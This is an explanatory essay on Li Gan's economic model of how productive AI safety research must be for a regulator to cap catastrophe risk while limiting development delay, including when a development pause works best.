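How much time safety research would need depends on how productive it is. The economist Li Gan examines this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a model he worked out with help from Claude. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe in any month below a ceiling. It also promises to limit how far development falls behind its full-speed schedule, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Gan asks when the regulator can keep both promises.

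His company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. What it learns about safety reduces the danger from every later model. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the rival's position allows another 12, for a total of 30.

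Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard rate about 57 times the ceiling, so the company must halve the hazard rate about 5.8 times. Even if it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. If the research were only half as productive, the company would need more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

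The two periods are equal when productivity is about 0.57 (17.2 ÷ 30) of the value Gan assumes. Below that level, no policy can keep both promises. Success is possible at higher productivity but not certain, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the more capable models.

Gan also describes a policy that would work at a productivity of 0.69. The company does only safety research for the first year, then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

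The company would serve no customers for 30 months. Over five years, customers would lose only 13% of the value they would otherwise have received, but few companies could survive 30 months without revenue. The policy might make sense for society but be impossible for a company to adopt alone. Gan assumes that the company obeys the regulator, so his model doesn't solve the conflict of interest.

The numbers are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the allowable delay from the project, and chose the productivity of safety research to fit its view that strict limits on risk would lower the 75% to about 40%. Other forecasters are less pessimistic, and Gan mentions surveys of AI researchers in which typical estimates are 5% to 10%.

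A lower estimate of the full-speed risk leaves his minimum productivity of 0.57 unchanged only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model's risk would be about four times that limit. The company would then need only about six months of safety research, and the regulator could keep both promises at a much lower productivity. The general result that some minimum productivity is necessary is more reliable than any particular threshold.

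The timing of the research matters too. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the weak models of that time to understand dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. In Gan's basic scenario, a one-year pause works best at the start, because what the company learns early protects every later model. If the company goes at full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, but by then waiting is also dangerous.

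Waiting is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and much of the early knowledge becomes outdated. When Gan assumes that research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin the pause is about nine months in. Even then, the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Amodei may be right about 2023, but under the model, companies have little reason to postpone a pause much longer once they can do useful safety research.

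Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Better evidence would help even if it didn't change the risk, because a regulator that has to allow for the possibility that the research is weak must demand a longer delay. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the company could keep both promises after 7.5 months of it instead of a year, and customers would lose about 4% of five years' value instead of 13%.
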